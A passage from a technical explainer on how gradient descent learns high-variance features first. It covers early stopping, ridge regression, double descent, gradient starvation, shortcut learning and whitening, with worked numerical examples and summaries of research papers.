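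## What does the mismatch do to test error?

A model that stops training too early misses useful features. But real datasets are finite and noisy, so a model can also train for too long and fit the noise. *Test error* is the average squared error on new examples, which are assumed here to come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Missed signal and fitted noise

Suppose the features are uncorrelated and the number of training examples, n, is much larger than the number of features. The target includes noise of variance σ² that is independent of the features. In a finite sample, this noise correlates slightly with every feature by chance, so the weight on a feature converges to β plus a chance error instead of β. The chance error has variance σ²/(nλ), which is larger for low-variance features because they need a bigger weight to account for the same amount of noise.

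Starting from zero, gradient descent covers a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to this slightly wrong destination. At time t the weight is therefore off by

−βe^(−λt) + (1 − e^(−λt)) × chance error

Squaring this, averaging over possible training sets and multiplying by λ gives the feature's share of the test error:

c·e^(−2λt) + v(1 − e^(−λt))²

where v = σ²/n. The first term is signal the model has missed so far and the second is noise it has fitted. (Noise in the new examples adds another σ², which no model can avoid and which the figures below leave out.)

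The variance λ cancels out of v, so every fully learned feature adds the same amount, v, to the test error, whether or not it is useful. Training estimates the weight on a low-variance feature badly, but the mistake has little effect on predictions because the feature hardly varies. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) derives the same formula and proves that the true test error is close to it when examples far outnumber features.

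### How much of each feature to learn

If we could choose the fraction learned, f, separately for each feature, the error c(1 − f)² + vf² would be smallest at

f = c/(c + v)

A feature that contributes nine times v should be 90% learned, one that contributes exactly v should be half learned, and a useless one shouldn't be learned at all. So the ideal fraction depends on the contribution, while the fraction gradient descent delivers, 1 − e^(−λt), depends on the input variance. The two are equal at

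t = ln(1 + c/v)/λ

The contribution affects this time only through a logarithm. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) finds that, in linear models with many equal-variance inputs, the best stopping time also grows roughly logarithmically with the signal-to-noise ratio.

In the two-feature example, v is 0.1 if there are 1,000 examples and the noise variance is 100. Feature 1 contributes 0.4, so it should stop at 80% learned, which it reaches at t ≈ 0.16. Feature 2 contributes 1, so it should reach 91%, but by then it is only 15% learned.

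| t | Feature 1 learned | Feature 2 learned | Error from feature 1 | Error from feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.400 | 1.000 | 1.400 |
| 0.16 | 80% | 15% | 0.080 | 0.728 | 0.808 |
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 2.4 | 100% | 91% | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.191 |
| End of training | 100% | 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

The best time to stop is t ≈ 2.4, when feature 2 reaches its ideal fraction. Feature 1 has been overfitted for most of that time, but this adds only 0.02 to the error. Stopping at the right time for feature 1 would make the total error about four times as large. Even the best stopping time improves on full training by less than 5% in this example.

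It helps far more when there are many useless features and they have low variance. Suppose only one of 21 features is useful, it contributes 1.4, and v is still 0.1. In the aligned case, the useful feature has variance 10 and the other twenty have variance 1. In the misaligned case, the useful feature has variance 1 and the others have variance 10.

| | Best stopping time | Error at that time | Error after full training |
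|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | t ≈ 0.18 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| Misaligned | t ≈ 0.008 | 1.39 | 2.1 |

Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.4, and full training does worse than that in both cases. In the aligned case, early stopping prevents nearly all of the damage, because the model learns most of the signal before it fits much noise. In the misaligned case, the model fits the noise first, so it does best if training stops almost immediately, when it has learned practically nothing. The useful feature is still as predictive as in the aligned case, and a model that used only that feature could reach an error of 0.09.

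### Early stopping and ridge regression

Ridge regression, with its penalty on the squared weights, makes a similar trade. For a penalty k, it learns the fraction λ/(λ + k) of each uncorrelated feature. Since c = λβ², the ideal fraction can be written in almost the same way:

λ/(λ + v/β²)

If all the coefficients are the same size, a ridge penalty of v/β² gives every feature its ideal fraction. Ridge regression therefore suits targets with no preferred direction, and early stopping suits them nearly as well, because the fraction it learns also rises with λ. Neither method can learn a low-variance feature while ignoring a high-variance one.

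Ali and colleagues prove that when t = 1/k, gradient descent always misses less signal than ridge regression, and the fraction it learns is at most 1.3 times as large. The fitted noise depends on the square of that fraction, so the total error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. If both methods use their best settings and the target has no preferred direction, the ratio is at most 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the difference was 0.4%.

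In the two-feature example, the best ridge penalty gives an error of 0.189, compared with 0.191 for early stopping. Ridge regression does slightly better because it separates the two features less sharply. When each method has learned 80% of feature 1, ridge regression has learned 29% of feature 2, while gradient descent has learned only 15%.

For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the bound of 1.69 only on average over targets with no preferred direction. They didn't know whether it held for every target, which matters when the signal lies in low-variance directions. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) largely settles the question. It shows that, with a suitable stopping time, the test error of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge regression, as long as the target is linear plus noise and the signal isn't too strong relative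 to the noise. The constant can be larger than 1.69.

Wu and colleagues also show that gradient descent can beat ridge regression. If the variances fall as 1/i² and the target is concentrated strongly enough in the leading components, the error can shrink as n^(−0.89) under gradient descent but no faster than n^(−0.80) under ridge regression. Ridge regression is slow to finish learning the high-variance features. With λ = 10 and k = 1, it still misses 9% of the weight, while gradient descent at t = 1 misses less than 0.005%. This advantage depends on the target aligning with the high-variance features, so it doesn't help with the mismatch.

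Even with a guarantee up to a constant factor, ridge regression can still have lower test error on a particular dataset. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that an optimal penalty can bring gradient descent close to the best possible error in a linear model, while optimal early stopping without a penalty can't.

### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

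People who use early stopping often stop training when the error on held-out data starts to rise. This works if the error has a single minimum. Each feature's share of the error falls until the feature reaches its ideal fraction, then rises towards v. But Heckel and Yilmaz point out that the sum of several of these U-shaped curves, with minima at different times, can fall, rise and fall again. This pattern is called *epoch-wise double descent*, an epoch being one pass through the training data.

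The two-feature example shows no such pattern, because feature 2 improves faster than feature 1 gets worse. If the variance of feature 1 is 100 instead of 10, both contributions stay the same, and v rises to 0.4, the pattern appears:

| t | Feature 1 learned | Feature 2 learned | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.40 |
| 0.0075 | 53% | 0.7% | 1.19 |
| 0.037 | 98% | 4% | 1.31 |
| 1.25 | 100% | 71% | 0.69 |
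| End of training | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |

If training stops when test error first rises, the model will have learned less than 1% of the more important feature. Test error reaches its lowest point after about 170 times as much training, and even full training gives a lower test error than the first minimum.

Heckel and Yilmaz calculate a separate step size for each feature so that all of them reach their ideal fractions at the same moment. In this example, that would remove the bump and lower the best error from 0.69 to 0.49. The calculation requires every feature's variance and contribution, which people seldom know, so Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning the step sizes by trial and error.

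*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) derives the test error curve for a linear model with many fast and many slow features. If the slow features are slow enough, the second fall in error comes so late that the curve looks like ordinary overfitting. The paper also varies the strength of weight decay, which acts like early stopping in this model. With strong weight decay, the model learns the fast features without overfitting them. With moderate weight decay, the error falls and then rises, because the model overfits the fast features but never learns the slow ones, which need large weights. With weak weight decay, the model eventually learns both and the error falls twice.

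Pezeshki and colleagues found the same three patterns when they trained a wide ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised, averaging over 50 runs. The match is only qualitative, and they didn't measure which features of the photographs were fast or slow.

The pattern in deep networks could also come from something other than unequal input variances. Heckel and Yilmaz trace it to layers that learn at different speeds. In a five-layer convolutional network, the convolutional layers learned faster than the final layer, and in a ResNet-18 the later layers learned faster than the early ones. Adjusting the layers' step sizes removed the second fall in test error and lowered the minimum error in both networks.

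Other experiments suggest that networks learn different features at different times. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) measured how much convolutional networks relied on shape rather than texture. This reliance rose and fell with the test error, including in one setting without label noise, where people had not expected double descent.

In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), large networks classified simulated collider events. Their test error fell twice on a dataset with unequal class sizes but not on a balanced one. The paper suggests this is because imbalance changes how fast the networks learn individual features. But the unbalanced dataset was also almost nine times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance.

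### When there are too few examples

The formula with v assumes enough examples for the sample variances to match the true ones. With fewer examples, some directions vary little in the training data by chance, although they vary as much as any other in new data. Training estimates the weights along these directions poorly, and the errors have their full effect on predictions for new data.

Advani and Saxe analyse this situation for inputs with equal true variances and a target with no preferred direction. The directions with the smallest sample variances cause the worst overfitting and are the slowest to learn, so early stopping works well. Overfitting is worst when there are as many examples as weights, because some sample variances are close to zero. With fewer examples than weights, the inputs in the sample don't vary at all along some directions. Gradient descent never changes the weights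 along these directions, so they cause no overfitting, but the model never learns the signal they contain.

*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* adds a spike to this picture. Its two-layer network now has more inputs than examples, and the target contains no noise. Let γ be the number of inputs per example, let the spike have variance 1 + ρ and every other direction variance 1, and let A be the component of the coefficient vector along the spike, where the whole vector has length 1. After full training, the test error is

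(1 − 1/γ) × [1 − A²(1 − (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ/γ)²)]

The variance of the target is 1 + ρA², and dividing by it gives the relative error, which is 1 for a model that always predicts the average. With three inputs per example and ρ = 20, the results are:

| Alignment A | Variance of the target | Test error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.628 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 21 | 0.238 | 0.011 |

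A well-aligned spike makes the relative error far smaller, but it doesn't help the network learn anything else. At A = 0.3, the spike accounts for about two thirds of the target's variance, and the network learns that part almost perfectly. It misses two thirds of the remaining variance, exactly the same fraction as without a spike.

With no alignment, the relative error is 0.67, the same as when the spike is removed by setting ρ to zero. The misaligned spike therefore doesn't change the final error, but it slows training because its variance limits the step size. In a plain linear model with these proportions, random-matrix theory predicts a largest sample variance of about 24 with the spike and 7.5 without it, so the largest stable step is about a third as big with the spike.

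### Many misaligned directions

A single useless direction does no lasting harm here because a model can't fit much with it, but a model with thousands of them can fit almost anything.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, give a general formula for the test error that allows any variances and any alignment. It covers linear regression as well as very wide networks in the lazy regime. Suppose there are again three inputs per example and no noise, but half of the directions have a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. After full training, their formula gives the following relative errors:

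| Where the signal lies | Relative error |
|---|---|
| In the high-variance half | 0.34 |
| Anywhere, if all variances are equal | 0.67 |
| In the low-variance half | 2.6 |

In the last case, the model does much worse than always predicting the average, even though the labels contain no noise. There are 1.5 high-variance directions for every training example, which is enough to fit the training data without the useful features. Gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest weights, and fitting the data with high-variance directions takes smaller weights, so the model memorises the training examples using mostly useless features. Early stopping can't fix this because gradient descent also learns the useless features first, and even the best ridge penalty only brings the relative error down to about 1.

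When features outnumber examples, more training doesn't necessarily correct the early preference for high-variance features. The preference can remain in the final solution and raise test error, even on data from the training distribution.

Mel and Ganguli (2021), in *A Theory of High Dimensional Regression with Arbitrary Correlations*, reach similar conclusions for ridge regression with noise. They hold the signal-to-noise ratio fixed and rotate the target from the high-variance directions towards the low-variance ones. The further they rotate it, the more examples the model needs to reach a given error, even with the best penalty for each case. When every component of the target is expected to contribute equally, error is lowest if all the input variances are equal and rises as they become more unequal.

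The best penalty also depends on alignment. With few examples, misaligned targets need a stronger penalty than aligned ones, mainly to limit how much noise the model fits. With many examples, they need a weaker one, because a strong penalty would suppress the low-variance features that contain the signal.

Unequal variances can also make the test error rise and fall as the *dataset* grows, even when every model trains to the end. Mel and Ganguli study inputs whose directions fall into a few groups with very different variances. With almost no penalty, the error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of directions in the highest-variance group, then again when it equals the number in the top two groups combined, and so on. The best penalty for each dataset size removes these peaks. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that, even without noise,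 training data from sources with different covariance structures is enough to produce several peaks in linear models built on random features.

Canatar and colleagues tested their theory on real images by using a neural tangent kernel to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and 8s from 9s. The error fell faster on the first task as the number of examples grew. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, so the difference came mainly from alignment, with the leading components accounting for more of the target in the first task. The theoretical curves closely matched the measured errors.

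Even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee a low error. Wu and colleagues construct a problem in which the target depends only on the spike. With 10,000 examples, the spike's variance is about 0.00025, and at least 100 million other directions have variances of 0.00000001 or less. Together, these directions have far more variance than the spike. Full-batch gradient descent uses them to memorise part of the training data, so it never learns the spike's full weight. Its error shrinks no faster than n^(−0.2) as the number of examples, n, grows, whatever the stopping time and even without noise.

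Stochastic gradient descent avoids this problem if it uses each example only once, because what it memorises about one example is little help in predicting the next. Its error on the same task shrinks roughly as (log n)/n. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, this rate gives 0.0009, compared with 0.16 for the earlier rate.

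## Does the early preference fade by the end of training, or does it last?

In linear regression with more examples than features and no redundant features, the early preference and any false credit always fade, because gradient descent reaches the same weights whichever feature it learns first.

Each feature in such a model can remove some error that no other feature can. That error keeps changing the feature's weight until the weight is right, however long that takes. The early preference can still last if training stops early, if the model has another way to remove the error, or if the error stops having much effect on the weights.

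### Exceptions to the shortcut

Nonlinear networks can lose an early preference too. In the coloured-digits experiment in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, the network learned colour almost immediately, but later in training its predictions depended mostly on the digit's shape. A network that uses only colour still gets one training image in ten wrong, and using shape can correct all of these errors.

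Adding random noise to the pixels made the network rely more on colour, although the noise contained no information about the labels. The paper suggests that a network can fit irrelevant signals instead of the true feature. Noise gives every image a unique pattern, so the network could memorise the exceptions to the colour rule without learning any shapes. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour.

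The paper also proves that full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut and small batches favour the true feature. But the proof treats training examples as players in an evolutionary game and assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features, so the experiment is probably the better evidence.

If two features always agree, the early preference lasts even in a linear model, as it did for the correlated pair at a correlation of exactly 1. If the features have sizes a₁ and a₂ in every example and their weights start at zero, feature 1 ends up supplying a fraction a₁²/(a₁² + a₂²) of every prediction.

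### When one feature is enough for the loss

Classifiers usually minimise the *logistic loss*, or its version for many classes, cross-entropy, instead of the squared loss. The model gives each example a score, which should be positive for one class and negative for the other. Multiplying the score by the label, +1 or −1, gives the *margin* m, which is positive if the classification is correct. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and an example's effect on the gradient is proportional to

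1/(1 + e^m)

This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Once the model classifies an example confidently, that example has little effect on any of the weights, even if the confidence comes from a single feature.

Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) called this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied features that occur in different numbers of examples and found that common features slow down the learning of rare ones.

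The simplest example has two features that always have the same sign as the label. Feature 2 has size 1, and we can vary the size of feature 1. The weights start at zero and train until t = 10.

| Size of feature 1 | Margin | Weight on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 2.2 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.07 |

Feature 2 is equally informative in every row, but its weight is about 30 times smaller when feature 1 is large than when feature 1 is absent. Longer training barely helps. When feature 1 has size 3, training ten times as long raises the weight on feature 2 from 0.46 to 0.69, compared with 4.57 when feature 1 is absent.

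Under the squared loss, two redundant features would divide the prediction in the same proportions. To see what is special about the logistic loss, the features have to be uncorrelated. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of example:

- Label +1, with features (4, −1) or (2, 2).
- Label −1, with features (−4, 1) or (−2, −2).

The features have variances of 10 and 2.5 and a covariance of zero. Under the squared loss, the best weights are 0.3 and 0.2, which give every example a score of +1 or −1. Doubling feature 1 halves its weight and leaves the weight on feature 2 at 0.2.

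Under the logistic loss, the weights grow forever, because a larger margin always reduces the loss a little further. Their ratio settles down, however, at the *maximum-margin* solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. At that scale, the weights on feature 2 are:

| Feature 1 multiplied by | Weight on feature 2, squared loss | Weight on feature 2, logistic loss |
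|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

So with the squared loss, the variance of feature 1 doesn't affect how much the final model uses an uncorrelated feature 2, but with the logistic loss it can have a large effect that longer training doesn't remove.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) prove a more general version in *Gradient Starvation* for very wide networks in the lazy regime, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay to separate two classes. They define a feature's *strength* as a singular value of the table of tangent features, which measures how much the network's output can vary along that feature. If two features are slightly coupled, meaning that some examples contain both, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the final network's response to the weaker one.

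The effect also appears in a ReLU network with 500 hidden units that classifies points in a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can just separate the classes, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different architecture and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

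Their evidence from images is harder to interpret. They used a noisier version of the coloured digits, in which shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour predicts it 85% of the time on average. Ordinary training gave only 23.7% accuracy when the relation between colour and label was reversed. But colour was the better predictor in the training data, so even an ideal classifier would have followed colour whenever the two disagreed. In the celebrity portraits, a ResNet-50 recognised hair colour with 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% for blond men. Blond men make up just 0.85% of the training data, so the network had few examples from which to learn that gender is an unreliable guide to hair colour.

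Starvation isn't always harmful. *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is still reliable in new data. The paper also describes a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network learns to follow the arrows, training doesn't push it to learn chess, although the book contains all the information it would need. The paper identifies the problem as the failure to learn chess, since the arrows are a reliable guide within the book.

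### Separating amplitude from predictivity

Hermann and colleagues object that the strength measure in *Gradient Starvation* mixes predictivity with availability, so they built data in which they could set the two separately.

Each example has two hidden values, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Within a class, each value has a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. Each value averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, so a larger μ separates the classes better. The core feature has μ = 1.28, so its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Hermann and colleagues multiply each value by an amplitude a and a random direction in 100 dimensions, then add the two resulting vectors to make the network's only input.

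We can easily check the objection in this set-up. If we ignore the correlation, a feature's squared strength is proportional to its average square, a²(1 + μ²), which rises with both amplitude and class separation. Raising a feature's predictivity from 0.6 to 0.9 at a fixed amplitude multiplies this quantity by about 2.5. However, the labels don't affect a feature's strength, because multiplying an example by −1 doesn't change the singular values. Shuffling the labels would remove every feature's predictivity without changing its strength.

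To measure reliance on the shortcut, Hermann and colleagues test the trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden values. The network's score is how closely its answers follow the sign of the shortcut minus how closely they follow the sign of the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is this score minus the same score for the statistically optimal classifier, and it lies between −1 and 1.

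The comparison with the optimal classifier matters because the shortcut is informative, so even that classifier uses it. If the shortcut is 85% predictive, for instance, the best linear rule gives the core value about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut value. Changing the amplitudes doesn't change this rule, since a classifier can undo any rescaling. Any effect of amplitude on the shortcut bias must therefore come from the network or its training.

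The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units. When both features were 90% predictive, it favoured the one with the larger amplitude. It even favoured a less predictive shortcut when the shortcut's amplitude was large enough. Hermann and colleagues then fixed the shortcut's predictivity at 85% and its amplitude at 64 times that of the core feature, and found that deeper networks were more biased. In another comparison, ReLU and tanh networks were more biased than linear networks with the same data and starting weights.

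All these networks minimised the squared loss, so the fading gradient of the logistic loss can't explain the bias.

### Why the linear models were nearly unbiased

Linear networks showed little shortcut bias, even though linear models have a strong learning-speed bias. This is possible because shortcut bias describes the model at the end of training, while learning-speed bias describes how it got there. The data also suit a linear model well, since the 100 inputs vary in only two directions and 3,200 examples are more than enough to determine two weights.

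The model still needs enough time to learn the core feature. An amplitude ratio of 32 is a variance ratio of 1,024, so with uncorrelated features and a step size of 1/λmax, a one-layer linear model would need about 3,000 steps to learn 95% of the core feature. The correlation between the features raises this to about 11,000. Hermann and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps, enough at this step size for the linear model to learn about three quarters of the slow component. After only 100 steps, the linear model would depend almost entirely on the shortcut.

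Once a linear model has fitted the shortcut, it can correct its remaining mistakes only by increasing the weight on the core feature. A ReLU network trained on the same data can also vary its output nonlinearly along the shortcut direction or fit individual examples. This is a plausible reason for the difference, although the experiments don't test it directly.

### A theorem about amplitude and class separation

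Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation, using the neural tangent kernel of a very wide two-layer network. They calculate how much a small change in each feature's amplitude would change the network's prediction function, and they count the network as biased towards the feature with the greater effect.

For a linear network, the two effects are always equal. For a ReLU network, they are equal up to the eighth derivative with respect to amplitude, and the first difference appears in the ninth. It has the same sign as

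a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The network is therefore more sensitive to feature 1 if a₁μ₁ is larger than a₂μ₂. This product is half the distance between the class averages along that feature. If the features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the one with the larger amplitude. To have the same effect as a core feature with 90% predictivity, a shortcut with 85% needs 1.24 times the core feature's amplitude, and a shortcut with only 60% needs about five times.

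The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and a difference that first appears in the ninth derivative is little guide to how strong the effect would be in practice. The proof also approximates the ReLU kernel with a quadratic function and assumes that the spread within each class is very small.

The first approximation seems harmless, because Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the calculation with 50 training examples and the exact kernel. But they kept the spread within each class at 0.01, so this doesn't test the second approximation. As the spread approaches zero, the classes stop overlapping and both features become perfectly predictive, whatever their values of μ. The theorem is then about the distance between the classes, which corresponds to predictivity only when the spread is held at 1.

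The result for linear networks also depends on how the theorem measures bias. Without spread within each class, the two features are redundant, and a linear model trained from zero gets a fraction a₁²μ₁²/(a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²) of its prediction from feature 1, so it favours the same feature as the ReLU network. The theorem counts it as unbiased because changing an amplitude rescales all its predictions by the same factor. The experiments are better evidence that linear models can be nearly unbiased, because their data had plenty of spread within each class.

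### Circles, squares and birds

In images, the area an object covers can act as its amplitude. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used their colours to represent the shortcut and the core feature. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict the label. When both shapes were equally predictive, the model's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative area. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the model was biased towards it even when it was less predictive.

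They found the same pattern in photographs. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background agreed with it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on those where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than for an optimal classifier. Networks trained to predict whether annotators had called a celebrity attractive also relied too much on whether the person was smiling.

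The optimal classifier in this comparison is given the type of bird and the background, whereas the network has to infer them from pixels after training on about 1,200 images. Some of the network's extra reliance on the background could therefore arise because birds are harder to recognise than backgrounds. Availability is meant to capture this difference in difficulty, but the comparison doesn't show that amplitude causes it.

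Other experiments made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey, and each change improved accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made networks use the bird more. The background's predictivity stayed the same, so these changes must have worked through availability. They had similar effects on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained.

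### A simple feature with no extra variance

A feature's availability depends on how easily the network can extract it, as well as on its amplitude. In one of Hermann and colleagues' experiments, both features had the same amplitude, but one passed through additional random nonlinear layers before reaching the network, which made it harder to extract. The network favoured the other feature.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a shortcut whose only advantage is simplicity. Every input is +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ (*exclusive or*, or XOR), so neither is useful without the other. The third input, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a fraction q of the examples.

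All the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so the principal components contain no information about which feature a network will learn first, and whitening would leave the data unchanged. But the shortcut is a single input, while the XOR rule requires a nonlinear combination of two inputs.

LaBonte and Muthukumar study a two-layer ReLU network that starts with small weights and minimises the logistic loss on fresh batches of examples. Training has three stages:

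1. In each hidden unit, the weight on the shortcut quickly takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule can grow by a similar factor per step, but they receive a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d for d inputs. The network soon predicts almost entirely from the shortcut.
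3. Most examples now have large margins, so their gradients shrink. This slows the growth of the shortcut weights and suppresses the XOR weights almost completely.

They prove that if exceptions are rare enough (q falls faster than 1/log d), the network still uses the shortcut after as much training as it would need to learn XOR without one. As d increases, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions.

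With a constant share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof, but they solve a simplified model with a single hidden unit. The shortcut weight stops growing when the network's confidence in the shortcut matches its true reliability, 1 − q. At that point, the ordinary examples and the exceptions pull the shortcut weight in opposite directions and cancel out. Both still push the XOR weight upwards, and it grows exponentially at the rate

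2q(1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/q)

If the XOR weight starts this phase at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut weight after the following times:

| Exceptions | Growth rate | XOR overtakes the shortcut at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | t = 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | t = 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | t = 571 |

In simulations of the whole network with enough exceptions, several hidden units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. The network then classified both groups correctly, although other units continued to detect the shortcut. Training on the coloured digits seems to follow a similar course, with the network gradually learning from the exceptions a feature that it ignored at first.

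Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network can prefer a simple feature over a more reliable complex one. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples made of zeros and ones. The network relied more on a linear feature that predicted the label 80% of the time than on an XOR feature that predicted it 90% of the time. With so few examples, the XOR feature may also have been hard to learn reliably.

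Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images in which two of three features (colour, shape and texture) each predicted the label perfectly. Both networks preferred colour to shape and shape to texture. Hermann and Lampinen also tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the upper layers of an untrained network, and found the same ranking.

This suggests that simplicity and variance are connected. A feature that is easy to read from an untrained network often accounts for much of the variation in that network's representation, even if it has no extra variance in the raw inputs. But ease of reading and variance are different properties, and Hermann and Lampinen measured only the first.

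### Equal accuracy, unequal representation

A preference can remain in a network's internal representation after it disappears from the network's outputs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several independent features through separate outputs, so the features didn't compete to predict the same label. Training usually continued until the network computed all of them almost perfectly.

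In one experiment, the easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network eventually output both with 100% accuracy on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard one. Its share continued to grow long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

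Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. A network can also compute a hard feature in many ways, using different intermediate results. When they counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs as part of the hard feature, the gap vanished, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

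How common a feature is also affects how much variance it takes up. Features present in half of the examples took up more than equally difficult features present in a tenth, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

The early preference does not always last. ResNets trained on images of single objects learned colour first, but shape accounted for more of the variance in their final representation. In simpler networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units, the hard feature ended up slightly ahead of the easy one.

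An unequal representation can mislead researchers who look only at its largest principal components. In one of the simpler networks Lampinen and colleagues studied, the first two components were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but identifying the hard feature better than chance required at least four.

The early preference also affects models that reuse the representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of networks that had already learned both features, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The first network's outputs no longer favoured either feature, but the easy feature had more variance in the representation that the new classifiers used.

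## Do rescaling, whitening, Adam or Muon remove the bias, and at what price?

Gradient descent learns high-variance features first because its corrections are larger along them. Transforming the inputs or using a different update rule can change those corrections. Several such methods weaken the learning-speed bias, but some also make predictions worse.

### Standardising the features

The simplest remedy is to divide every feature by its standard deviation, which gives each one a variance of λ = 1. This is enough for a one-layer linear model with uncorrelated features, because all the weights then approach their final values at the same speed. A two-layer model with tiny starting weights then learns the most important feature first. Its learning speed for each feature depends on that feature's covariance with the target, which equals the square root of the feature's contribution when λ =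 1.

Standardising doesn't remove correlations, so the useless feature in the correlated pair still gains false credit. It gains less, because its first gradient falls from 1.8 to 0.6, compared with 1 for the useful feature.

| | Original units | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| First gradient, useless against useful | 1.8 against 1 | 0.6 against 1 |
| Peak useless weight × standard deviation | 0.48 | 0.24 |
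| Useful weight at that moment | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Steps to learn 95% of the useful feature | 44 | 9 |

The last row uses a step size of 1/λmax. Training is faster because the condition number falls from 15 to 4. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the condition number is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so it is still 199 when ρ = 0.99.

### Whitening and Newton's method

Whitening removes the correlations too. Newton's method has the same effect on a linear model but leaves the inputs alone. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which is Σ for a linear model with squared loss. The gradient is Σ(w − β), so the step becomes

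w ← w − ηΣ⁻¹Σ(w − β) = w − η(w − β)

The input variances cancel, so each step closes the same fraction η of every weight's remaining gap. With η = 1, training takes one step. In the correlated pair, the first update changes from (1, 1.8) to (1, 0), so the useless weight stays at zero.

Equal speeds are a disadvantage if the unequal ones were helping. Consider again the 21 features of which only one is useful. The useful feature contributes 1.4, and each fully learned feature adds 0.1 to the test error through noise. On whitened inputs, the model has always learned the same fraction f of all 21 features, so its error is

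1.4(1 − f)² + 2.1f²

This is lowest at f = 0.4.

| Inputs | Lowest error with early stopping |
|---|---|
| Original, useful feature has high variance | 0.16 |
| Original, useful feature has low variance | 1.39 |
| Whitened | 0.84 |

Whitening therefore works like insurance against misalignment. It makes the bad case better and the good case considerably worse.

### Too few examples to whiten safely

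The damage can be much greater when examples are scarce. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, study networks whose first layer connects every input to every hidden unit and starts with random weights that favour no direction. They prove that such a network can use the inputs only through the dot products between pairs of examples, which measure how similar the examples are.

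This follows from the update rule. A gradient descent step on the first layer changes its output for a given example by a weighted sum over the training examples. Each training example's weight includes its dot product with the given example. This holds for any loss function and any later layers.

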